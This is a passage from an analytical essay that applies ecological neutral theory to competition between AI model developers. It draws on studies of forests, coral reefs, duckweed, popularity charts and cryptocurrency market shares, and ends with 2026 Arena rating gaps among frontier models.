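| Yearly swing in log ratio | Leader's share after one typical year, from equal shares | Until one side is down to 10 percent | Until the ratio is 1 in 100 | Until the ratio is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 480 years | 2,100 years | 8,500 years |
| 0.2 | 55% | 120 years | 530 years | 2,100 years |
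| 0.5 | 62% | 19 years | 85 years | 340 years |
| 1 | 73% | 5 years | 21 years | 85 years |

The relevant column depends on how small a lineage can get before its developer abandons it, which may happen long before the last customer leaves.

With a million places and a swing of 1, the formula gives about 190 years until one lineage is left. Drift alone would take 690,000 years if customers choose yearly. Danino and colleagues include both fluctuations and drift in their equations, which shortens the 190 years by about a tenth. They also find that modest fluctuations barely affect how long a newcomer with one place lasts, because drift matters more while a lineage is tiny.

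The difference is even larger in the Amazon, where the most common tree species have about a billion trees each and a generation takes about 50 years. Under drift alone, a species would need about 50 billion years to grow that large from a single tree, longer than the age of the universe. Kessler and colleagues estimate that it would take 50,000 to 150,000 years with the fluctuations measured on Barro Colorado Island.

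With a swing of 1, the middle 90 percent of contests take between 4 and 56 years to reach a ratio of 1 in 100. The trailing lineage has a better chance of winning than its share suggests. If it holds 10 percent of the market, it has a 38 percent chance of reaching a ratio of 10,000 to 1 in its favour before its rival does. Under drift, its chance of winning would be 10 percent.

### How long each lead lasts

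The yearly swing depends on both the size of the leads and how long they last. Suppose customers choose monthly, the lineage in front always has a 10 percent advantage, and the lead changes hands at random times, every six months on average. The swing is then about 0.8, and one lineage falls to a hundredth of the other's size after about 36 years. If the same lineage stayed in front, this would take about four years. With leads of 1 percent, it would take about 3,000 years if the lead changed hands and 39 years if it didn't.

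Rivals that trade the lead at random therefore last much longer than they would if one of them kept it, but in a large market they don't last nearly as long as exact equals would. Danino and colleagues add that the averaging fails if one rival leads long enough to displace the others. In the 10 percent example, that would take several years.

The random walk also assumes that past leads don't affect who is ahead next. If two developers took strict turns, each with a 10 percent advantage for six months, the first one's share would go from 50 to 64 percent and back every year, and these swings would never eliminate either of them. Real developers might fall somewhere between random leads and strict turns, since a developer that has just fallen behind has a strong reason to hurry its next release. V should therefore be calculated from how far the ratio moves over several years, because using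 month-to-month changes could make the contest look much shorter than it is.

### Small lasting advantages matter less

Changing leads also make small lasting advantages less decisive. Suppose one lineage is better by a proportion s per year on average, in addition to the fluctuations. Starting from equal shares, its odds of winning are about N^(2s/V) to 1, by the standard result for a random walk with a slight bias. Under drift, the odds were about e^(Ns/2) to 1, which rises far faster with N.

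With a million places and yearly choices, a lineage with a lasting advantage of 1 percent is practically certain to win if nothing else varies. If the yearly swing is 0.3, it wins 96 percent of the time, and if the swing is 1, only 57 percent. A billion places would raise this last figure only to 60 percent. Danino and colleagues show that the lasting advantage does decide the contest in a large enough community, but with a swing of 1 and the same 1 percent advantage, that would require far more places than any market could have.

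### When fluctuations protect rare lineages

Fluctuations can also lengthen coexistence, if rare lineages lose little in bad periods and gain a lot in good ones. Ecologists call this the storage effect. *The effect of environmental stochasticity on species richness in neutral communities* (Danino, Shnerb and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a forest with 20 trees of species A and 80 of species B. Each year 20 trees die, regardless of species, leaving on average 16 of A and 64 of B, and the species favoured that year fills all 20 gaps. A therefore gains 16 trees in a good year but loses only 4 in a bad one, which pushes the forest back towards even shares. In a less extreme version, Hidalgo and colleagues find that persistence time grows as N^(1/d) in large communities, where d is the average length of a good or bad period in generations. Fluctuations lengthen coexistence if d is below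 1 and shorten it if d is above 1.

*Coexistence of Insect Species Competing for a Pulsed Resource* lists three conditions for the storage effect. Species must respond differently to a changing environment, they must survive bad periods well, and the strength of competition must vary with the environment. AI lineages would meet the first condition if releases put different ones ahead at different times. The second would require most customers to stay when their model falls behind, perhaps because of long contracts. The third would hold if a large lineage in a good period competed mostly with itself because it already held most of the contracts up for renewal.

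Suppose contracts last three years, so a sixth of them end every half-year. In a good half-year, a small lineage wins on average twice as many of these contracts per existing customer as its large rival, and in a bad half-year it wins half as many. Its customer base then grows by a sixth in the good period and shrinks by a twelfth in the bad one, so after one of each it is 7 percent larger. If every customer chose again each half-year, the lineage would double and then halve, with no net gain.

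The storage effect disappears easily. If customers leave because their model has fallen behind, fluctuations change the rate of losses, and Danino, Shnerb and colleagues find that this makes rare species less secure. The effect is also absent if each contest involves only two individuals, as when two customers compare models and both end up with the better one. It also depends on d, the length of a lead divided by the time between a customer's choices. If leads last six months and customers sign three-year contracts, d is one sixth, which is short enough for the effect to occur, but if they choose monthly, d is 6 and the changing lead shortens coexistence.

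### Protection from small disadvantages

The storage effect can also protect lineages that are slightly worse on average. Kalyuzhny, Kadmon and Shnerb (2014), in *A generalized neutral theory explains static and dynamic properties of biotic communities*, simulated a Moran process with 20,000 individuals. Migrants filled about 1 in 1,000 gaps, and each species' chance of filling any other gap was proportional to its abundance times its current fitness. The simulation redrew every species' fitness at random ten times per generation, and one species also had a lasting advantage over the others.

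Without fluctuations in fitness, any advantage let the superior species take over, leaving only rare species beside it. With moderate fluctuations (a variance of 0.5), many species coexisted despite a small advantage, but the community collapsed when the advantage reached 1, compared with the other species' average fitness of 10. Stronger fluctuations, with a variance of 3, prevented collapse even at that advantage. Kalyuzhny and colleagues attribute this to the storage effect, which their model includes because fitness affects which species fills a gap but not which individuals die.

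Danino and colleagues give a limit for two species. If periods are short enough for the storage effect to work, it can protect a species whose lasting disadvantage is less than half the square of the size of the fluctuations. Leads of 20 percent could therefore protect a lineage that is up to 2 percent worse on average, and leads of 10 percent could protect one that is up to 0.5 percent worse.

In simulations by Danino, Shnerb and colleagues, with 10,000 individuals and occasional new species, stronger fluctuations raised the number of species when good and bad periods were short and lowered it when they were long. When species also had lasting differences in fitness and periods lasted 0.6 generations, the number of species was highest at an intermediate fluctuation strength.

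### Dominance or even sharing

The storage effect weakens as the number of species grows. In *The dominant–egalitarian transition in species-rich communities*, Kessler, Shnerb and Amir (2025) model many competing species that share a total capacity K. All receive migrants at the same rate μ, and their growth rates fluctuate independently around the same average. Changes are proportional to a population's size, so a rare species changes slowly in absolute numbers and can stay rare for a long time. Without migration, all species but one eventually fall below any given level, however low.

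With migration, the community can be in either of two states. In the dominant state, a tiny fraction of the species makes up half of the community, and this fraction shrinks towards zero as more species are added. In the egalitarian state, the fraction levels off above zero. Among the more common species, the number with abundance n falls roughly as n^(−β), and the community changes from dominant to egalitarian as β rises past 2.

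In simulations with a capacity of 10,000 and a migration rate of 0.6, about 8 percent of the species made up half of the community when the fluctuation strength was 0.015, and about 4 percent did when it was 0.02. A strength of 0.04 was close to the transition, and at 0.08 the community was in the dominant state, where a tenfold increase in the number of species only about doubled the number needed to make up half. Stronger fluctuations, less migration and a larger total capacity all push a community towards dominance. The transition still occurred when Kessler and colleagues made competition between species slightly unequal.

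They then fitted the model to real communities with thousands of species. Gut and ocean microbes were in the dominant state, Amazon trees were in the egalitarian state, and the world's birds were close to the boundary. The fits don't prove that fluctuations around a common average caused these patterns, because chaotic interactions between unequal species can produce the same distribution of abundances.

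Only a handful of developers compete at the AI frontier, too few for a sharp transition of this kind, but migration matters however few species there are. In the AI market, the equivalent of migration would be a steady supply of customers that reaches every lineage however small it becomes, perhaps because companies insist on a second supplier. If the market grew tenfold and this supply stayed the same, the push towards dominance in the model would be the same as if the fluctuations had become about three times as strong.

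## What tests of neutral theory in nature found

Neutral theory predicts how many species should be common or rare at a given moment and how fast their abundances should change. Ecologists have tested both predictions, sometimes on the same forest. Neutral models usually match the abundances well, but most of the communities ecologists have followed over time change faster than drift could change them.

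### Fitting the abundances of a forest

The usual test groups species by abundance and compares the number in each group with a model's prediction. Volkov, Banavar and colleagues did this in *Neutral Theory and Relative Species Abundance in Ecology* for 21,457 trees of 225 species on Barro Colorado Island. In the best fit of the neutral formula, migrants filled about one in ten gaps left by dead trees, and θ, the biodiversity number, was about 47. They also fitted the lognormal, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of abundance, which assumes nothing about births and deaths. The mismatch with the data (the chi-square statistic) was 3.20 for the neutral formula and 3.89 for the lognormal, even though the lognormal had three adjustable numbers and the neutral formula had only one.

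They were answering McGill, who argued in *A test of the unified neutral theory of biodiversity* (2003) that the neutral curve has to fit better than reasonable null models, and who preferred the lognormal. The argument went on for years. Mutshinda (2008) recounts that Etienne and Olff found in 2004 that the lognormal did slightly better and in 2005 that the neutral curve did at least as well, while Williamson and Gaston rejected both curves. Volkov and colleagues themselves found that the lognormal did slightly better for a forest in Malaysia, and wrote that such fits are not an adequate test of a theory.

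Very different processes can produce the same curve, because it shows only how many species have each abundance, not which species they are or whether they are growing or shrinking. *The maximum entropy formalism and the idiosyncratic theory of biodiversity* ignores all similarities between species, whereas Hubbell's theory ignores all differences, yet it arrives at the same log-series as simple neutral models. Chisholm and Pacala (2010), in *Niche and neutral models predict asymptotically equivalent species abundance distributions*, proved that a model with strong niches also gives the neutral curve when there are very many species. They concluded that neutral processes drive abundances in highly diverse communities, but that a neutral fit cannot show that niches are absent. A reply, *Independent species in independent niches behave neutrally*, calls their result an artefact, because the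 species within each separate niche of their model behave neutrally.

Kalyuzhny and colleagues fitted Hubbell's model and their own, in which each species' fitness fluctuates, to the 1995 abundances of species in the forest on Barro Colorado Island. Hubbell's model accounted for 93.0 percent of the variation and theirs for 92.7 percent, so the abundance curve gave almost no reason to prefer either. But the two models make very different predictions about how abundances change over time.

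### Abundances that swing too widely

Under drift, the variance of the change in a species' numbers is proportional to its abundance, so Kalyuzhny and colleagues divided each change by the square root of the starting abundance:

Y = (n₁ − n₀) / √n₀

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of trees at the start and end. If only drift is at work, Y has the same variance for rare species as for common ones.

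Suppose a tenth of the trees die and are replaced over five years. Drift then typically changes a species of 100 trees by about 4 or 5 trees and a species of 10,000 by about 45. If the weather also makes each species grow or shrink by about 5 percent, that adds a change of about 5 trees for the rare species and 500 for the common one. The weather's effect is hard to detect in the rare species because it is about the same size as drift, but in the common species it is about eleven times as large.

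On Barro Colorado Island, the variance of Y over five years rose strongly with abundance. Changes over both 5 and 20 years were also too large for drift, which would produce such changes less than once in 10,000 tries. The model with fluctuating fitness was compatible with both sets of changes except in the smallest populations, perhaps because luck varies more among real trees than the Moran process allows. The forest's species mix also moved away from its 1985 state faster than drift predicts.

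Kessler and colleagues studied the same forest, fish caught on the cooling-water screens of a British power station between 1980 and 2008, and prairie plants that researchers in Kansas mapped every year from 1932 to 1972. In all three, the variance of species' proportional changes grew steadily with the time between counts, as it does when conditions fluctuate. Drift also makes this variance grow, but very slowly for common species, so the growth alone is weaker evidence than the link with abundance.

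Some studies of change over time favour drift. *Measuring change in biological communities* concludes that the Barro Colorado censuses from 1982 to 2015 are consistent with neutral dynamics, because the mix of species changed less than it would have if the trees had been shuffled at random among the censuses. But shuffling does not show how much change drift would cause, and because trees live long, the mix would change slowly under almost any theory. *Neutrality and the Response of Rare Species to Environmental Variance* is better evidence because it compares changes with a neutral model. Drift generally explained the changes when the measure emphasized abundant species, but when it emphasized rare ones, the communities were more stable over 3 to 24 months than drift predicted.

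### Coral reefs and rocky shores

Corals seemed a promising case for neutral theory, because reefs hold many coral species with few obvious ways to divide up resources. In *Coral reef diversity refutes the neutral theory of biodiversity*, Dornelas, Connolly and Hughes (2006) tested the theory with coral counts from the Indian and Pacific oceans. Dornelas's doctoral thesis, *Coral assemblages and neutral theory* (2006), describes the test in full. The test covered 60 sites in each of three reef habitats, spread over five regions from Indonesia to French Polynesia. At each site, researchers identified and counted the colonies under ten 10-metre lines.

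Dornelas estimated migration and diversity from the abundance curves, simulated neutral reefs with those values, and scored the similarity of pairs of sites from 0 (no species in common) to 1 (identical abundances). On reef slopes, the average similarity was 0.77 to 0.88 in the simulations, depending on the region, but only 0.25 to 0.60 on the real reefs. Similarity also varied far more between pairs of real sites, with a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.13, compared with about 0.02 in the simulations.

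Earlier critics had expected the opposite result, with sites more alike than neutral theory predicts, because niches should make sites more similar than drift does. Dornelas's explanation is that even neighbouring reefs have different environmental histories and that coral species respond to them differently. Very low migration could also make neutral reefs dissimilar, but only if migrants filled fewer than one in 1,000 gaps, and the abundance curves implied that they filled 75 to 92 percent. Distance doesn't explain the result either, because similarity varied just as much among sites less than 10 kilometres apart. The test compares places rather than times, though, so it is only indirect evidence about how fast reefs change.

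Maritan (2007) argues in *Patterns of relative species abundance in rainforests and coral reefs* that models in which species barely affect one another approximate both kinds of community well. The argument again relies on abundance curves, so it does not explain the differences between reefs.

Gotelli and McGill point out that researchers can test the neutral model more directly if they estimate its parameters from separate data. Wootton (2005), in *Field parameterization and experimental test of the neutral theory of biodiversity*, did this on a rocky shore, and neutral theory predicted the results poorly. Wootton's long-term records, held in the ocean data archive BCO-DMO, list the species found at fixed points in the mussel-covered zone. Researchers can use records like these to test functional equivalence itself, by checking whether the chance that another species takes over a point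 depends on which species occupies it.

### Species that would have to be too old

Drift is also too slow to explain the ages of common species. A species that starts with one member takes roughly n generations to reach n members by drift, and about as long again to disappear. For a songbird with ten million members and a generation of three years, each of these stages takes about 30 million years. Kessler and colleagues note that fossils suggest a species typically lasts a few million years. They quote the ornithologist Robert Ricklefs, who concluded that drift is "simply too slow" to explain the turnover of songbirds.

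For new species, the theory errs in the opposite direction. *A niche remedy for the dynamical problems of neutral theory* (Noble and Fagan, 2015), which cites Ricklefs and Nee among the critics, explains that the theory's average species lifetime is too short. Most new species begin with one individual and soon vanish. In a forest of a billion trees, the earlier formula for newcomers gives an average lifetime of about 21 generations, or roughly 1,000 years if a generation lasts 50 years.

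Defenders answer this with protracted speciation, the idea that a new species takes a long time to become recognizably distinct. Lineages that die out before then never count as species, so the average lifetime of those that do is longer. This is a reasonable fix for the short lifetimes, but it does not make common species any younger. Letting fitness fluctuate, so that species are equal only on average over time, does reduce their age. Noble and Fagan instead add niches that help rare species recover, which lengthens the average lifetime and eliminates extremely long ones.

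### Neutrality as a baseline or an approximation

Another defence is that neutral theory was always most useful as a null model. Dornelas concludes this despite the coral results, because the direction of the mismatch pointed to a cause that earlier critics had overlooked. But this defence doesn't justify trusting the theory's estimates of how long competitors last.

Many ecologists see neutrality and strong niches as two ends of a range. *Neutral theory and the species abundance distribution* (Matthews and Whittaker, 2014) distinguishes hard neutrality, in which species are completely equivalent, from weak neutrality, in which a neutral model explains a community moderately well although its species differ. Noble and Fagan report that the seven most common species in a Peruvian forest were too abundant to fit the neutral model, and that Hubbell himself obtained a good fit by adding small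 differences in survival.

Where a community falls on this range may depend on scale. Zgaga, Villegas and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-neutrality across scales in a hyperdiverse tropical forest*, divided the Barro Colorado plot into squares and looked for groups of species that grow together or apart more than chance explains. With squares 5 metres wide, the forest differed clearly from a neutral model, but with squares at least 25 to 30 metres wide, the number of such groups matched the model's. A separate measure gave a similar scale. Two stems 5 metres apart were the same species 15 to 21 percent more often than the trend at longer distances implied, and this excess disappeared between 20 and 35 metres.

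Zgaga and colleagues conclude that a neutral model can describe the forest above this scale even though its species are not equivalent. However, the two or three strongest patterns remain stronger in the forest than in the model, and the match is limited to spatial patterns. In the same plot, Kalyuzhny and colleagues found that the total abundances of species changed too much for drift to explain, so a forest's spatial patterns can look neutral even when its changes over time are not.

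### Duckweed in 48 tanks

Experiments can separate drift from selection by starting the same community many times. Jewell and Bell (2022), in *A basic community dynamics experiment*, filled 48 outdoor tanks with four species of duckweed, tiny floating plants that can reproduce in less than a week. Twelve tanks received each of four starting mixtures, in which each species made up 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the weight. Each tank began with roughly 1,900 to 3,000 plants, and the experiment lasted 12 weeks, or about a dozen generations. Drift would make tanks with the same starting mixture become less alike over time, while selection would make the tanks converge even if their starting mixtures differed.

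Selection came to dominate. *Lemna minor* took over most tanks whatever its starting share, and two other species became rare. Jewell and Bell estimate that the tanks would eventually have held about 70 percent *Lemna minor*, 25 percent *Spirodela polyrhiza* and 5 percent for the other two species combined. Drift is very unlikely to have produced such a change, because in a community that stays at 2,000 plants, a species that starts with a quarter of them typically gains or loses only about 5 percentage points in 12 generations.

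The balance between drift and selection differed among species. Drift accounted for most of the variation in *Spirodela polyrhiza*, mainly because its average starting share was already close to the share that selection favoured. The estimates of drift include any accidental differences between tanks, so they are probably too high.

Each species tended to gain share when it was rare and lose share when it was common. Selection of this kind would let several species coexist instead of favouring a single winner. Counting errors may exaggerate the effect, because a species that researchers overcount in one census will appear to decline by the next. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat drift and competitive exclusion as the only possibilities.

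### The variance test as a method

The variance test works for any competitors that hold a countable number of places. If a lineage has a share x of N independent places, drift over t generations gives its change in share a variance of about

2x(1 − x)t / N

under Moran's rules, and half that under the Wright–Fisher convention, as long as the change is small. To run the test, divide the square of each observed change by this variance and average the results over many lineages and periods. Under drift the average should be about 1.

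For example, a lineage with 20 percent of 10,000 places typically moves by about 0.6 percentage points in a generation. If it moves by 5 points, the ratio is 78. How the ratio varies gives some clues about the cause, but a single large ratio does not identify it.

| Pattern in the ratio | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 1 for lineages of every size | Drift is sufficient |
| Above 1 by the same factor for small and large lineages | Fewer independent places than assumed |
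| Higher for larger lineages, up to half of all places | Changes that affect a whole lineage at once |
| Rises with the time between counts, with changes in a steady direction | A lasting advantage |
| Falls as the time between counts grows | Counting errors, which do not build up |
| Below 1 | Something pushes shares back towards a balance |

Several of these causes can act together, so the table is a guide to what to check next. The number of places and the length of a generation must also come from separate evidence, because otherwise anyone could make the ratio equal 1 by choosing a suitable N. Such evidence is easier to get in a forest, where researchers can count the trees, than in a market where many customers may follow one decision.

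A ratio near 1 does not prove that the competitors are equal. In a large market, an advantage far too small to distinguish from drift over a few generations can still decide which lineage wins.

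## What neutral models explain in markets and culture

People and firms often follow one another when choosing AI models, so tests of neutral theory on human choices are more relevant to AI models than tests on forests or reefs. Researchers have compared neutral models with records of baby names, hit albums, dog breeds and, in most detail, cryptocurrencies.

### Random copying

Standard economic theory assumes that consumers compare products on price and quality, but *Shelf space strategy in long-tail markets* (Bentley, Ormerod and Madsen, 2018) describes markets with many products and little to distinguish them. In such a market, copying somebody else's choice is a sensible rule.

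In the model, N people each make one choice per round. Most copy the choice of a random person from the previous round, so the chance that a copier picks a given product equals that product's share of the previous round's sales. A small fraction, ν (usually written μ in papers on copying), pick something new. This is the Wright–Fisher process with new entrants, where the people are the places and the products are the lineages.

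As in the earlier calculations with new entrants, a few products sell very well and most sell very little. That pattern is stable, but which products sell well keeps changing.

Evans and Giometto (2011), in *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models*, note that random copying reproduces some features of Neolithic pottery, music charts, baby names, patents and dog breeds. Baby names are close to an ideal case for neutral theory because every name costs the same and hardly any name works better than another. Because AI models differ in price and quality, the theory may not work for them even if it works for names.

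### Turnover in popularity charts

Often the only available record is a list of the most popular items. In 2007 Bentley and other colleagues proposed a simple rule for how fast such a list should change under random copying. If the list has y items, the number of new ones per round is about

z = y√ν

If one choice in 100 is new, a top ten gains about one new item per round and a top forty gains about four. Population size hardly affects these rates, because a larger population produces more new items but each must be copied more times to reach the list.

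Bentley and colleagues report that the rule fits American records of first names, dog breeds and pop music. Billboard's top 200 albums chart replaced an average of 5.6 percent of its entries per month for almost 30 years, from the 1950s to the 1980s. If a round lasts a month, the rule implies that about one choice in 320 was new.

Evans and Giometto tested the rule in simulations with about 6,000 combinations of population size, list length and innovation rate. It fails when newcomers are so rare that there are too few surviving products to fill the list. Every newcomer then enters the list immediately and usually drops out a round later, so turnover equals the number of newcomers, whatever the length of the list. In one simulation of a top 20 list, 180 people chose among at most 11 surviving products. The rule predicted 0.63 new items per round, but the simulation produced only 0.18.

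The rule is a fair approximation when the list is full. In populations of 100,000 to 144,000, it overestimated turnover by 7 to 18 percent. But population size has some effect on turnover, which rose by roughly half when the population was raised from 180 to about 4,000. The rule fails completely in the Moran process.

Both failures make it risky to estimate the entry rate for AI models from a ranking. A top ten might include nearly every large developer, and customers reconsider their choices at different times, as in the Moran process.

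### Cryptocurrencies as neutral competitors

Cryptocurrencies are a closer comparison. They are digital products that anybody can launch, and many are near-copies of Bitcoin with small changes, such as a different total supply or a different time to confirm a transaction. ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics of the cryptocurrency market*, collected weekly data on 1,469 of them between April 2013 and May 2017, when about 600 were active. They calculated each coin's market value, which is its price times the number of coins in circulation, as a share of the total for all coins.

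Individual coins rose and fell quickly. Bitcoin was always first, but 33 coins held the next five ranks at some point, staying in a rank for 12.6 weeks on average. The market as a whole was much steadier. From the end of 2014, about seven coins appeared and about seven disappeared each week, and the distribution of market shares hardly changed from year to year.

The researchers compared this with a Wright–Fisher simulation of 100,000 places, each standing for about $100,000 of investment. Bitcoin held every place at the start. To represent trading, each place copied a random place from the previous week, every week. An average of seven new coins entered per week, each starting with 10 to 20 places because real coins entered with an average value of about $1.5 million.

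The simulation reproduced four features of the market:

- **Distribution of shares.** With all the weeks pooled, the number of coins with a share near x fell roughly as x^(−1.58). Neutral theory predicts x^(−1.5), which is within the margin of error.
- **Turnover.** The number of different coins that reached the top ranks during a year grew in proportion to the number of ranks counted.
- **Time in each rank.** Coins kept high ranks for longer than low ones, by about the right amount.
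- **Bitcoin's decline.** Its share fell along a roughly straight line.

Bitcoin declines in the simulation even though it is no worse than its rivals. Every week, seven new coins enter with 15 places each, taking 105 of the 100,000 places, mostly from Bitcoin. Each existing coin loses about 0.1 percent of its places per week on average, or about 5 percent per year.

ElBahrawy and colleagues concluded that investors showed no detectable agreement about which coin was best. They also found the same distribution of market shares among coins that used different methods of confirming transactions, and suggested that technical advances had not yet been decisive. As with forest abundance curves, though, the neutral model's fit is weak evidence that the coins were equal.

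The simulation also badly underestimates the market share of Bitcoin's rivals. A calculation from its settings shows that about 500 coins should survive after four years, which is close to the real number, but that Bitcoin's largest rival should hold only about half a percent of the market and the five largest together less than 2 percent. In reality, the five largest held more than 20 percent, and Ethereum alone was worth $15 billion, compared with Bitcoin's $35 billion. Ethereum was more than a copy of Bitcoin because it could also run "smart contracts", programs that carry out agreements automatically.

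### What happened to Bitcoin's share

The study fitted a straight line to Bitcoin's share, which fell by 3.5 percentage points per year, and projected that it could be around 50 percent by 2025. The neutral simulation would have given almost the same forecast. The table compares the simulation's expected share, calculated from the rate at which entrants take places, with Bitcoin's actual share. The yearly averages come from Lim's *Bitcoin Dominance on the Rise for 3rd Consecutive Year* (2025), and the latest figure comes from EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Share Falls One Percentage Point as Altcoin Gauge Reaches 48* (2026).

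| Period | Expected in the neutral simulation | Real share |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 94% | 88.5% |
| 2016 | 84% | 82.6% |
| 2018 | 75% | 44.6% |
| 2020 | 67% | 62.7% |
| 2022 | 60% | 39.3% |
| 2025, to July | 52% | 59.3% |
| 17 November 2026 | 48% | 59.3% |

The forecast for Bitcoin's share in 2025 was off by less than ten points, but the path there was far from a steady decline. On 16 May 2017, three days after the study's data ended, the share fell below half for the first time. Fortune's *Bitcoin’s ‘Altcoin’ Cryptocurrency Rivals Are Finally Catching Up* (2018) reported a fall from 56 to 36 percent in one month. In the simulation, entrants take about 0.2 points a month and drift typically moves the share by about 0.3.

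The later recovery in Bitcoin's share is just as hard to explain by drift. Its yearly average rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, while drift among 100,000 places would typically move it by about 2 points in three years. A neutral lineage's expected share also can only fall when entrants keep arriving.

The variance test gives a similar result for the whole period. Between 2013 and 2025, changes in Bitcoin's yearly average share had about 150 times the variance in the simulation, after adjusting for entrants and the smoothing from averaging. The share moved as if about 650 independent investors chose each week, instead of 100,000.

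Part of the reason is that market value doesn't count independent choices well. If Bitcoin's price doubles, the value of every existing holding doubles too, even if no one switches coins. Many of the swings also followed events that affected a whole coin or group of coins at once. CoinGecko's *Bitcoin Dominance* attributes the fall in 2017 to the rise of Ethereum and a boom in initial coin offerings, in which new projects sold their own coins to raise money. It links the recovery to investors seeking safety after the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and later to American approval of funds that hold bitcoin.

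Bitcoin ranked first in every yearly snapshot from 2014 to 2026, although its share of the ten largest coins' value fell from 87 to 64.9 percent, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin, Ethereum, Crypto Sector Transformation and Dead Coins Analyzed in New Report* (2026). It would almost certainly still be first in the neutral simulation, because it started with the whole market and its rivals started with almost nothing, so its lead doesn't show that it is better.

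The cryptocurrency case therefore matches what ecologists found on Barro Colorado Island. A neutral model can reproduce the distribution of market shares, which depends largely on how often competitors enter and disappear, and still fail to predict what happens to the leader. For AI models, a good fit to the current distribution would not help much in forecasting how long the leading developer will stay ahead.

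### When popularity attracts customers

Random copying favours popular products in proportion to their popularity, so a product with twice the customers attracts twice as many new ones. In some markets, large firms attract a more than proportional share of new customers. ElBahrawy and colleagues expected this to happen with cryptocurrencies if people came to use them mainly for payments, since a means of payment is more useful when more people accept it.

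Hickey (2023), in *Simple model of market share dynamics based on clients' firm-switching decisions*, adds this effect to a Moran process. At each step, one random client reconsiders and chooses firm i with probability

pᵢ = (nᵢ^α + β) / K

where nᵢ is the firm's number of clients and K makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent α sets how strongly size attracts clients. The constant β gives every firm some chance regardless of size, even a firm with no clients yet, so a higher β means easier entry. If α is 1 and β is 0, the process is neutral and one firm eventually takes every client. If α is 1 and β is small, β is approximately the entry rate ν.

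Hickey simulated 2,500 clients and found that small changes in α made a large difference. The second column of the table is calculated from the formula, ignoring β.

| α | New clients per existing client at a firm twice its rival's size | Resulting market | The leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.4% fewer | Many small firms | Changes often |
| 1, with a low β | The same | A few sizeable firms in a clear order | Usually changes soon, but sometimes stays for very long periods |
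| 1.05 | 3.5% more | One dominant firm and many tiny ones | Practically never changes |

In the middle case, the probability that a lead lasts for time t falls off roughly as t^(−1.5). Most leads are brief, but there is no typical length beyond which a lead becomes implausible. Neutral competition can therefore produce a long-standing leader with a stable set of runners-up. When entry is easier, more firms share the market and their ranking changes faster.

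An α of 1.05 has such a strong effect because the advantage grows with the lead. Suppose two firms start with 60 and 40 percent of a large market, and no others enter. The larger firm starts with an advantage of only about 2 percent per client, but reaches 90 percent of the market in about 35 generations, or three years if clients choose monthly. If the advantage stayed at 2 percent, this would take about 90 generations.

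The change from many firms to one also becomes more abrupt as the number of clients grows, which fits the earlier result that small advantages matter more in a large market. With a million clients and an α of 1.001, a firm twice its rival's size has an advantage of only 0.07 percent, but that is enough to override drift. A large market therefore behaves neutrally only if α is almost exactly 1.

An α below 1 has the opposite effect, because small firms gain more clients in proportion to their size. Hickey found that such markets never became highly concentrated, even when entry was very difficult. An α below 1 could arise if large firms struggle to provide good service, or if products are so alike that small firms can compete on price.

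Network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, push α above 1. Hickey's examples are social media, video calls and, to a lesser extent, ride-sharing apps, whose users rarely interact. A chat assistant's users don't need to be connected, which suggests a weaker effect. But a popular model could still attract more tools and compatible software.

Switching costs, such as the work of rewriting software for another supplier, make clients stay where they are. Hickey suggests representing them as a higher β for each client's current firm. If these costs are the same at every firm, their main effect is that clients make real choices less often. This lengthens a generation and slows both drift and displacement, but it doesn't make the larger firm more attractive to a client who does decide to move. Switching costs also make entry harder, because a newcomer has no clients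 to keep.

There is some evidence that ordinary markets are close to proportional copying. The economist John Sutton studied yearly shares in 45 Japanese markets over 23 years and found that the typical percentage change in a firm's share was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that share. Drift produces the same pattern in all but the largest firms. If most changes had affected all of a firm's customers at once, large and small firms would have seen similar percentage changes. Hickey's simulations matched Sutton's pattern when α was 0.95 or 1 but not when it was 1.05. The pattern counts against a strong advantage of size in those markets, but it is consistent with either neutral copying or a slight advantage for small firms.

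Rules can also stop a popular firm from taking over the market. *A Bayesian nonparametric approach to modeling market share dynamics* (Prünster and Ruggiero, 2013) uses the mathematics of population genetics to simulate markets in which firms lose and regain small units of market share. In one version, an antitrust authority sets a maximum share, and any firm above the maximum loses units until its share is back below it.

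In market models, "neutrality" can mean that every firm is equally likely to lose a unit, whatever its size. This differs from functional equivalence, which applies to individual units rather than firms. If one of ten firms holds half the market, each of its units is one-ninth as likely to be lost as the average unit at a rival. Treating all firms equally can therefore give the largest one a considerable advantage.

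## Whether frontier models are close enough to drift

The best models from the leading developers now get almost the same ratings in blind comparisons, but the remaining gaps are much too large for neutral theory to apply, and buyers do not treat the models as interchangeable. Developers' shares of business spending also change too fast for drift to explain, unless a few dozen decisions, or at most a few hundred, determine them.

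### How close the ratings are

On the website Arena, people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If two models are d points apart, the higher-rated one should win this fraction of their comparisons:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The table gives each developer's best score for everyday text. The March scores come from Stanford HAI, and the November scores from Arena (2026), except for Alibaba's, which comes from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The win rates are calculated from the formula.

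| Developer | March 2026 | Leader's win rate against it | Late November 2026 | Leader's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | (leader) | 1,507 | 53% |
| xAI, later SpaceXAI | 1,495 | 51% | 1,493 or lower | 55% or more |
| Google | 1,494 | 51% | 1,527 | (leader) |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 53% | 1,493 or lower | 55% or more |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 58% | 1,484 | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 61% | 1,493 or lower | 55% or more |
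| Meta | 1,335 | 72% | 1,512 | 52% |

The leading developers used to be much further apart. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model was 205 points ahead of Google's, which corresponds to a 76 percent win rate. By March 2026 the top four developers were within 22 points of one another.

The rankings also change quickly. Meta went from far behind to second place in eight months, while OpenAI fell out of the top 15 models. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September with 1,509 points and lost it four days later to a Google model with 1,525.

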